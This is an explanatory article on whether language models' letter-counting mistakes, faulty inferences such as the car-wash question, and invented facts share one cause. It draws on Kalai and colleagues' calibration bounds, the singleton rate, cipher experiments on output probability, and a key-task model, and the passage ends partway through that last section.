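# Do Counting Errors, Logical Errors and Hallucinations in Language Models Have the Same Cause?

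## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, based on how likely each piece is to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. They sometimes miscount the letters in a word, make arithmetic mistakes, draw conclusions that do not follow, and state false facts in the same tone as true ones. A popular explanation attributes all these mistakes to one cause, usually that the model continues text instead of computing or knowing anything.

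In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and told it to reply with only the number if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The word has one D, but the model answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, again telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

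The third prompt comes from Mastodon, a social network, where a user asked in February 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the user tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up by the company Opper in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. In a separate poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 37 of 50 models chose walking. Llama 4 Scout's answer included the true but irrelevant reasons that walking is better for the environment and saves the trouble of parking.

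The wrong answers look alike, but the information each model needed was in a different place. The letters of DEEPSEEK were in the prompt. Kalai's birthday was missing from the prompt and may appear in the training text once or never. Most models can state that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found that models which had gone along with impossible tasks of this type could often state the relevant common sense once the researchers removed the original task.

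The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a version of the one-cause claim in *Humans versus Machines*. He argues that a single statistical process, which works out a probable sequence of words, produces a model's correct statements as well as its mistakes. In a longer essay, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he more specifically blames the lack of world models, by which he means stable internal records of things and their properties that a system updates as the things change. He uses this to explain invented book titles in a newspaper's summer reading list, illegal chess moves, and a case where Claude calculated 8.8 − 8.11 as −0.31 (it is 0.69). In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay used next-token prediction to explain the car-wash answers, saying that a model that has not encountered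 this kind of question before can get it wrong.

Marcus's two versions are different claims. A process that underlies every output, including the correct ones, cannot by itself explain why a particular output is wrong. The explanation also needs a factor that is present when the model fails and absent when it succeeds. The lack of a world model would be such a factor, but someone would have to show that a world model is missing in both the subtraction and the reading list.

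### How a model produces an answer

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. Kalai and colleagues report that DEEPSEEK is split into D/EEP/SEE/K. The model receives a code for each token, not the letters inside it, so it has to learn in training which letters EEP contains.

From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

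p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a model that spreads its probability over many dates can output three different birthdays in three attempts.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A token's loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Training therefore favours true sentences only to the extent that people tend to write them. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) also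 points out that the model always continues real text in training but continues its own output in use, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. This stage includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that human raters or automatic graders score well.

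Many models now write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Reasoning models are models trained to write a long chain of thought. Kalai and colleagues report that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, counts letters reliably. It spells out D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K, checks the letters one by one and arrives at 1. Each letter it writes becomes a separate token in the input for the next step, so the model does not have to count in a single pass over the word's four opaque chunks.

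A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model can still produce false statements. If a model gave each of 365 dates an equal chance of being Kalai's birthday, it would be perfectly calibrated, but any date it output would almost certainly be wrong. To avoid the error, it would have to decline to answer, for example with "I don't know". Researchers call this abstention.

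A prior is how likely an answer or association is based on training text alone, before the details of the question have any effect. For example, short distances are associated with walking, whatever the errand. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information, such as the current count in a list, from a model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an output.

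### What counts as a hallucination

People often express the claim that these errors have one cause by calling them all hallucinations. The word has no settled meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its use from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, to summaries with unsupported content, and then to false statements in general. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on factual questions might not, because it is true.

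In the narrow sense, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement given as if true. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues count the DEEPSEEK answers as intrinsic. The birthday answers are extrinsic. The advice to walk to the car wash is a poor recommendation, but it is doubtful that it is a false statement, so it is at best a borderline case under this definition.

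In its broad sense, "hallucination" covers almost any wrong output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, comes close to this sense by applying the term to incorrect or inaccurate statements, made in a highly confident tone, that do not fit the input or the real world. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) uses "numeric hallucination" for a wrong number that a model produces because it is common in text. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) also counts faulty inference as hallucination, but distinguishes it from wrong knowledge. On average, about half of the errors involved faulty inference and 42 per cent involved wrong knowledge, with some errors in both groups.

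If "hallucination" means any error, then miscounts, bad inferences and invented facts are all hallucinations by definition. No experiment could provide evidence against this, and it does not help anyone decide what to repair. The narrow sense does not settle whether these errors share a cause either, because it also classifies outputs by how they look rather than how they were produced.

Liu and colleagues try to define hallucination by its cause. They reserve the word for errors where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong. They exclude planning errors, where the picture is right but the action is bad, and incentive errors, where the model may be uncertain but its training favours a confident answer. Their formal test, however, uses only the output. An answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the world that the evaluator has chosen as the reference.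 An invented birthday therefore counts as a hallucination whether the model had stored a wrong date or had no date and guessed. Distinguishing these two cases requires looking inside the model or changing its training.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a broader survey, classifies failures along two axes. The first is the type of reasoning. Embodied reasoning concerns the physical world, and the rest is either informal (intuitive judgement) or formal (logic, mathematics, code). The second is the type of failure. Fundamental failures are intrinsic to how the models work and occur across many tasks, limitations are specific to a particular application, and robustness issues occur when a small change of wording changes the result. The survey classifies failures in counting and basic arithmetic as fundamental failures of formal reasoning, but the causes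 it collects for fundamental failures are quite varied.

| Failure | Causes that Song and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Counting | Tokens that hide letters; how the model encodes position; the make-up of the training data |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | Rules of thumb in place of an algorithm; limited numerical precision |
| Failing to get "B is A" from "A is B" | Training that runs in one direction only |
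| Failing to combine facts that the model has separately | No overall planning |
| Sticking to a default response when the context calls for another | Attention that disperses over complex input; next-token training |

The car-wash answer would fit best in the last row, the only one that names next-token training itself. A survey reports other people's explanations without testing them against each other, so the table does not rule out a single cause. It does show that specialists who study one failure at a time mostly give different causes. The birthday error has no obvious place in the table. Song and colleagues define reasoning failures broadly enough to include factual errors, but recalling a date takes no reasoning.

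### Four meanings of "same cause"

Two people can accept the same experiments and still disagree about whether these errors share a cause, because the phrase can mean several things.

"The same cause" can mean a shared statistical description, in which the same mathematics predicts how often a model will err on any task. Kalai and colleagues offer such an account, in which errors arise where a model cannot tell valid answers from invalid ones. To support it, one would measure the quantities in the mathematics separately for counting letters and recalling birthdays, and check that they predict both error rates. Even if they did, this would not establish what mechanism produces the errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute invented birthdays to facts that follow no pattern, and miscounted letters to a model that fits the task poorly.

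Marcus's claim is about a shared internal process, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. It would help to find that a probe trained on false birthdays also detected miscounts without retraining. That would not be enough, because a probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading what the model has computed, as *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes. Researchers would also need to show that altering the activations the probe reads changes both kinds of error. One finding already points against a shared process. According to *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), models that miscount ten repeated words can hold the right count internally, and some of them output it when commas replace the spaces. A model that never learned a birthday has no right answer to hold, so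 the same failure cannot explain why it gets the birthday wrong.

A shared training incentive is a third possibility. If graders give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. A natural test is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether wrong answers lose points, then compare them on all three prompts. Even a clear result would explain only why the model answered at all, not why it chose a particular answer, such as 3 for the number of Ds.

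For someone who has to use or repair a model, the most important question is whether these errors have a common cause in the strict sense, meaning one factor that produces several kinds of failure, so that changing it changes all of them. The evidence for this would be a single remedy, aimed at the suspected factor, that reduces miscounts, faulty inferences and invented facts together. Such evidence is easy to misread. A larger model trained on more text may improve on all three for separate reasons, and a model that abstained on every question would make no false statements but still be unable to count. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program that operates web pages has an internal representation of a page that lacks the Submit button. Good calibration can make the program report that it is uncertain, but it still can't submit the form.

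DeepSeek-R1 hints at what separate causes would look like. This reasoning model counted letters reliably, but it was also one of three models that Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and it invented a title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005. The real dissertation dates from 2001. Writing out steps can recover letters that are in the prompt, but it cannot supply a title that the model does not have. The evidence is thin because it comes from one question about one person.

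### Why dates and settings matter

Models in 2026 rarely miscount the letters of a short word when they reason step by step or run code to count them. The DEEPSEEK prompt of May 2025 allowed neither, because it required the number with no commentary. The result shows what DeepSeek-V3 did without written steps, so it is poor evidence about an assistant with a chain of thought and tools. Song and colleagues report that even reasoning models have trouble counting, but they draw on studies from 2024 and 2025 and include harder character-level tasks such as reordering and replacement.

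Settings mattered for the car wash too. Hay said the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky added that the question no longer works as a test, because it has circulated online and models have since learned it. In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,145 new questions with a similar trap. The best model avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time, and eight of the twelve did so less than 30 per cent of the time. The researchers had selected questions on which a strong model had already failed, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

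## Errors as a failure to tell valid answers from invalid ones

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues describe miscounts and invented facts in the same statistical terms. Their analysis of pretraining compares producing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. The main result of this analysis is that a well-calibrated model that judges badly must also produce errors, at roughly twice the rate of its misjudgements. Statisticians have studied for decades why classifiers misjudge, so the result lets the researchers apply known causes of misjudgement to language models.

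### The Is-It-Valid problem

Each plausible text belongs either to the set of valid texts, V, or to the set of errors, E. "There is 1 N in PIANO" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" are in V, while "There is 1 G in CAT" is in E. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier labels one text at a time as valid or invalid. Half of the texts come from the training distribution, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance.

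A language model can be used as a classifier by comparing the probability it gives a text with a threshold of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Texts with a probability above the threshold are labelled "valid", and all others "invalid". For a birthday in a fixed format there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27 per cent.

For any base model, the following then holds:

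err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and err_iiv is the probability that the thresholded model mislabels a text in the Is-It-Valid problem. |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. A version for prompted models has the same form but replaces |V| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and |E| with the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

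The proof covers the two ways to mislabel a text. The classifier labels an error as valid when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the Is-It-Valid problem with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The classifier labels a valid text as invalid when the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. If such texts make up 30 per cent of the training distribution, they add 15 percentage points to err_iiv, because only half of the test texts come from that distribution. A calibrated model also generates texts at or below this threshold about 30 per cent of the time. Valid texts can account for little of that 30 per cent, since there are only |V| of them and each has such a low probability. The rest must be errors.

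The model from the previous section, which gives each of 365 dates an equal chance, provides a simple check of the bound. Every date has probability 1/365, just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. That makes err_iiv one half and δ zero. With one valid answer, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73 per cent.

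### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is only useful if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small because a model with a large δ has an easy way to reduce its cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model generates texts above the threshold 70 per cent of the time, but those texts make up only 60 per cent of the training distribution, so δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of those texts by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, gives a loss whose slope at s = 1 is 0.7 − 0.6, which is δ. Lowering s slightly below 1 therefore lowers the loss. Training continues to adjust a model while small changes still reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this change should not end up with a large δ.

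OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

A model can avoid the errors that the bound would otherwise require by being miscalibrated. Suppose one in ten training responses to birthday questions is "I don't know", and a model gives that response every time. It never makes an error, and its δ is 0.9, which is large enough that the bound no longer requires any. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. In the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), they add that a post-trained model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should not hallucinate.

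### Birthdays and the singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues call a birthday an arbitrary fact because no pattern connects one person's birthday to another's, so a model can only learn each one from a text that states it. In their formal setting, the correct answer to each question is drawn at random, independently of the others. If an answer never appears in the training data, training therefore provides no information about it, and no classifier can do better than a coin toss on that question.

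The error rate therefore depends on how often a model has to answer questions that its training data did not cover. The singleton rate, sr, estimates this. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Suppose a corpus has ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about one other celebrity, and two from obituaries of two different people. Its singleton rate is 2/10. According to an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source would be about people the corpus has not covered.

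With a probability of at least 99 per cent, any training method gives a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates and N = 10⁸, this becomes

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A calibrated model would therefore get at least about 18 per cent of its birthday responses wrong. The errors would be about people like those in the obituaries and hardly ever about Einstein. The third term shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. With only a million examples, it is about 0.12, which lowers the bound to about 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the dates for the rest. At N = 10⁸ its error rate is at most about 20.1 per cent, so in this idealised setting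 the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not model prompts or "I don't know" responses. Miao and Kearns tested the earlier result in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records that listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated, so that the share of facts seen only once ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. As that share increased, the percentage of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the error rate could stay below the share of facts seen only once without violating the bound.

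They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. To change only calibration, they kept the data fixed and gave a small part of it extra weight. Showing T5-Small 5 per cent of its examples ten times each in the last stage of training cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40 per cent, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and only early repetition reduced their hallucinations, by 8 to 10 per cent.

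This is good evidence that both quantities in the bound affect invented facts, at least in small models trained on artificial data. Miao and Kearns did not test the exact size of the effect, because the coefficients varied too much between models. The study is also not fully independent of the theory. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala in the acknowledgements, and the reviewers they list, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", have the same initials and affiliations as those two. The experiments did not include letter counting or arithmetic. Miao and Kearns say it is an open question whether repeating examples would help or harm tasks that require a general rule.

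Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in the Kalai–Vempala setting, a model that gives up calibration can avoid hallucination only by no longer producing statements absent from its training data. If a model gives such statements any probability, it will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and a larger corpus alone does not change this. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but false for counts, because anyone who can spell LADDER can work out that "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" is true without having read it.

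Many facts lie between these extremes. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, and counted how often a model produced an answer that was known to be correct but newer than its training data. Models made more of these discoveries when more facts appeared only once in their training data. The singleton rate, which predicts invented birthdays, can therefore also predict correct new answers. When the rate is high, a model often has to go beyond its data, and whether it then gets the answer right depends on how much of a pattern there is to follow.

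### Letter counting as a poor-model error

Counting letters follows a simple rule, so a model that has learned it can count the letters in a word that no training text has discussed. When a model miscounts, Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model. Either no model in its family can represent the rule well, or some can but this one fits it badly.

To measure the first problem, they define opt(G) as the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the family can reach with any threshold. If every question has exactly one valid response, so that "I don't know" counts as an error, then

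err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

where C is the smallest number of plausible answers to any question. Suppose there are seven plausible counts and the best achievable misclassification rate is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. The error rate is then at least 2 · (6/7) · 0.3, or about 51 per cent. This bound has no δ because the model cannot avoid an error by abstaining.

Researchers can calculate opt(G) for trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases, so it gives each ending the same probability in both sentences. Its best misclassification rate, opt(G), is therefore one half, and with two possible endings the bound gives an error rate of at least one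 half, however much text the model is trained on.

Kalai and colleagues have no such calculation for letter counting. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted and DeepSeek-R1 did not. If the two models had similar training data, as they assume, the data were good enough for the task and R1 was the better model for it. They also consider that the question may be unlike anything in the training data, but think this matters less because reasoning models answer it correctly.

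The contrast makes it unlikely that V3 failed because it lacked a stored fact. It does not show whether other models of V3's type could count in a single step, and the paper gives no estimate of opt(G) for counting. The 51 per cent bound also does not quite fit the DEEPSEEK prompt, which asked for a number only if the model knew it and so made "I don't know" a valid response. With two valid responses and six wrong ones, the general inequality gives 2 · 0.3 − 2/6 − δ, or about 27 per cent minus δ. V3 was a post-trained chat assistant, so its δ may have been large. The bound is compatible with V3's ten wrong answers out of ten but does not predict them.

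### Other reasons for misclassification

Kalai and colleagues list three further factors, one of which is computational hardness. If a user asks a model to decrypt a message and the code is secure, no efficient program can tell the right text from a random one without the key. The classifier then does little better than chance, and a calibrated model that attempts an answer will almost always be wrong. Unlike in the birthday example, the information the model has may fully determine the answer, but finding it would take too long.

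Another factor is distribution shift, where the questions people ask differ from the text a model learned from. The paper's example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The car-wash question probably fits best here, although the paper does not discuss it or give a bound for faulty inferences.

The last factor is errors in the training data, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which a base model may reproduce. The inequality assumes error-free data, so the proof does not cover this factor, which could only add to the error rate.

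### One inequality, several causes

The inequality holds for any base model and any division of texts into valid ones and errors, as long as the training text is valid. The proof does not depend on why the classifier fails. If someone labeled "walk" as an error in the car-wash case, the inequality would apply to that answer too, but it would not explain why a model gives it.

For questions with one valid answer, the link between judging answers and producing them is even closer. If every question has the same number of plausible answers, the misclassification rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is a fixed multiple of the error rate. With seven possible counts, a model that is wrong 51.4 per cent of the time has an average misclassification rate of 30 per cent, whatever the reason for its mistakes. The classifier uses the model's own probabilities, so its misclassification rate is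 another measure of the same counting errors.

The errors are explained by whatever makes the misclassification rate high. For birthdays this is the singleton rate, a property of the training data. For trigram models it is opt(G), a property of the model family. Adding a second obituary for each person would reduce the singleton rate but would not help V3 count letters. Written steps do not supply missing facts either, as R1's invented dissertation title showed. These are separate causes under the strict definition of a common cause.

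The researchers' own descriptions are mostly consistent with this. Santosh Vempala, one of the four, said in a talk that the theorem lets you "trace back the reason" for a hallucination, which could be too few examples, a poor model or computational complexity. In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues call the analysis "an organizing lens for a range of error phenomena".

The best candidate for a shared cause in the theory is the pressure towards calibration. Pretraining pushes a model to match its training text, which mostly contains answers, so the model answers even when it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that abstained whenever it was unsure could avoid both false dates and false counts. The pressure to answer would be one cause of false statements, though it would not explain why the model lacked the right answer. This explanation also requires the model to be unsure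 in both cases, which the inequality does not guarantee.

The theory gives less support to the popular explanation that models fail because they predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and that people also speak one word at a time. Their proof assumes only that the model approximates the distribution of its training text, so it also applies to a system that produces a whole paragraph at once. The Nature version places more emphasis on next-word prediction as the source of the pressure towards hallucination. The two versions are compatible, because next-word training is one way to fit a distribution and the theorem is the same in both.

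The preprint makes this point "from a purely statistical perspective, ignoring computation". That omission matters a lot for counting, because writing out the letters gives a model more computation to work with. The way a model produces text may therefore be part of why it is a poor model for counting, even though it makes no difference when the model is asked for a birthday that the training data never mention.

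### Arguments that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a more sweeping claim, that no language model can avoid hallucination. It uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. The paper lists the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s output, the answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. If the correct answer to each input sᵢ differs from the outputs of all the models h₀ through hᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The paper extends the result to all computable language models.

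*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats this argument and adds two other limits. Some problems can't be solved by any algorithm, and some functions that a model could learn in principle would require more examples than anyone can supply. It concludes that hallucination is pervasive.

Infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but they make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that in one formal setting a generator may be unable to stop making errors, yet its error rate can approach zero. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states a similar position. Diagonalization also does not identify which everyday questions a model will get wrong, because it defines the correct answers to differ from the models' answers.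 The number of Ds in DEEPSEEK does not depend on what any model answers, and a very short program can count them.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, worked out sums such as 3 + 8, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, they accept that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, since some questions are unanswerable, but say that a model can abstain on those.

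The disagreement is largely about whether abstaining is an error. Diagonalization works only if any output, including "I don't know", can be ruled incorrect. If "I don't know" is always valid, a program that never says anything else makes no errors. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) excludes this counterexample by counting refusal as a failure to complete the task. One of its examples is a prompt to write a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of writing. Refusing is a failure but not a false statement, so under the narrow definition of hallucination, a program that always says "I don't know" still never hallucinates.

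The program would be a very limited assistant. It needs a different part for each job, because the database cannot add and the calculator has no facts about gold. It would output "I don't know" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, unless someone had stored the answer or added a letter counter.

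## Familiar patterns that override what the question says

The inequality in the previous section holds regardless of why a model fails to tell right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that an association common in the training text outweighs the details of the question, which could cause miscounts, faulty inferences and false facts. Of the internal processes that researchers have proposed as a shared cause, this one has the most evidence.

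### Ciphers and the pull of common text

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode a message, the reader moves each letter back by the same number. The method works equally well for an ordinary sentence and a string of unrelated words.

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used such ciphers to test whether a message's content affects how well language models decode it. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The researchers call this sensitivity to output probability, and they found it in most of the models and tasks they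 tested. For example, GPT-4 reversed lists of words with 97 per cent accuracy when the answer was likely and 53 per cent when it was unlikely.

The models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and it appears over 100 times as often in Internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3 per cent for each of the other shifts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were better at calculating (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31, which takes the same steps but has no special use. Most of the models also counted lists more accurately when the length was a round number. Hidden letters can't explain the cipher results, because the models passed a test of spelling their own tokens, and a shift of 12 hides no more letters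 than a shift of 13.

The explanation uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well an output fits the input, and the second is how likely the output is as a piece of text. Only one output fits a cipher message, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second should make no difference. But a model estimates the fit imprecisely, so it gives wrong outputs some weight. In one test, the correct sentence contained "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose, for illustration, that the model estimated the fit at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", but that "changed" is 20 times as likely in this sentence. Multiplying the factors gives 0.1 × 20 = 2 for "changed" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted", which favors "changed" by about 2.2 to 1.

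If a model has almost no information about which answer fits, its output depends almost entirely on the prior. For example, GPT-4 was given a message about a professor who had founded a newspaper, encoded with a shift of 10, and decoded it as "To be or not to be, that is the question".

This suggests how one process could contribute to very different errors. A model that is unsure falls back on its prior, whatever made it unsure, so the prior could supply both a false count and a false date. That would explain which wrong answer the model gives, but not why it was unsure. On that second point, McCoy and colleagues treat birthdays differently from ciphers. When they asked for the birthdays of public figures, the probability of the input, the name, had a large effect on accuracy. It had little or no effect on most other tasks, which don't depend on recalling a particular fact. With a cipher,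 the model could work out the right answer, though a familiar wrong answer competes with it, whereas the model may have no right answer at all for an obscure person's birthday.

The researchers expect similar effects in any system that models the distribution of text, although the title attributes the effects to autoregression (next-word prediction). Kalai and colleagues took a similar view of errors in general.

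### Do the effects survive written reasoning?

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an answer straight away. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode shift ciphers step by step. It scored almost perfectly on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the shifting. With letters, even with a chain of thought, its accuracy still depended on how probable the correct output was, on memorisation, and on slips in the intermediate steps.

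In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the original tests on it. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Output probability therefore still affected accuracy, although the model was often better overall than its predecessors.

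Task frequency had almost stopped affecting scores on the original tests. o1-preview scored 100 per cent when it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent when it used the second letter, a much rarer task. Earlier models had been far worse at the rare version. But scores this close to 100 per cent leave little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12 when the answers were less probable. Even with acronyms, it used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare version to reach nearly the same accuracy.

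*Strategy-Induct* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes a method for generating instructions that tell a model how to approach a task. On shift ciphers, the instructions helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on its low setting. If stating the rule helps most with rare shifts, the models were probably not applying it reliably before. None of these systems is recent, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models.

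### The key-task model

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply a similar idea to the car-wash question. In their account, a model implicitly does two things before it answers. It picks out a key, a feature of the prompt that indicates what the question is about, such as "50 metres" or "car wash". It then retrieves a task that goes with the key, such as choosing a way to travel by distance or working out what the errand requires. A key and a task together form a path to an answer. The probability of answer *y* to prompt *z* is a sum over all paths:

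P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t)

The first factor is the weight the model gives to a path with key *k* and task *t*. The second is how likely that path is to lead to *y*.

Let π(k, t) be how often a key and task occur together in the training text. The correct path is (k\*, t\*) and leads to the answer y\*. The shortcut, (kₛ, tₛ), is more common in training and leads to the wrong answer yₛ. The main theorem, with ≳ meaning "roughly at least", is

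P(yₛ | z) / P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k\*, t\*)] · [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)] ≳ 1

Suppose short distances make up 1 per cent of the keys in the training text and car washes 0.1 per cent, and each key comes with its own task half of the time. The two paths then have frequencies of 0.005 and 0.0005, a ratio of 10. If each path leads to its own answer 90 per cent of the time, the second ratio is 1, so the model is about ten times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive".

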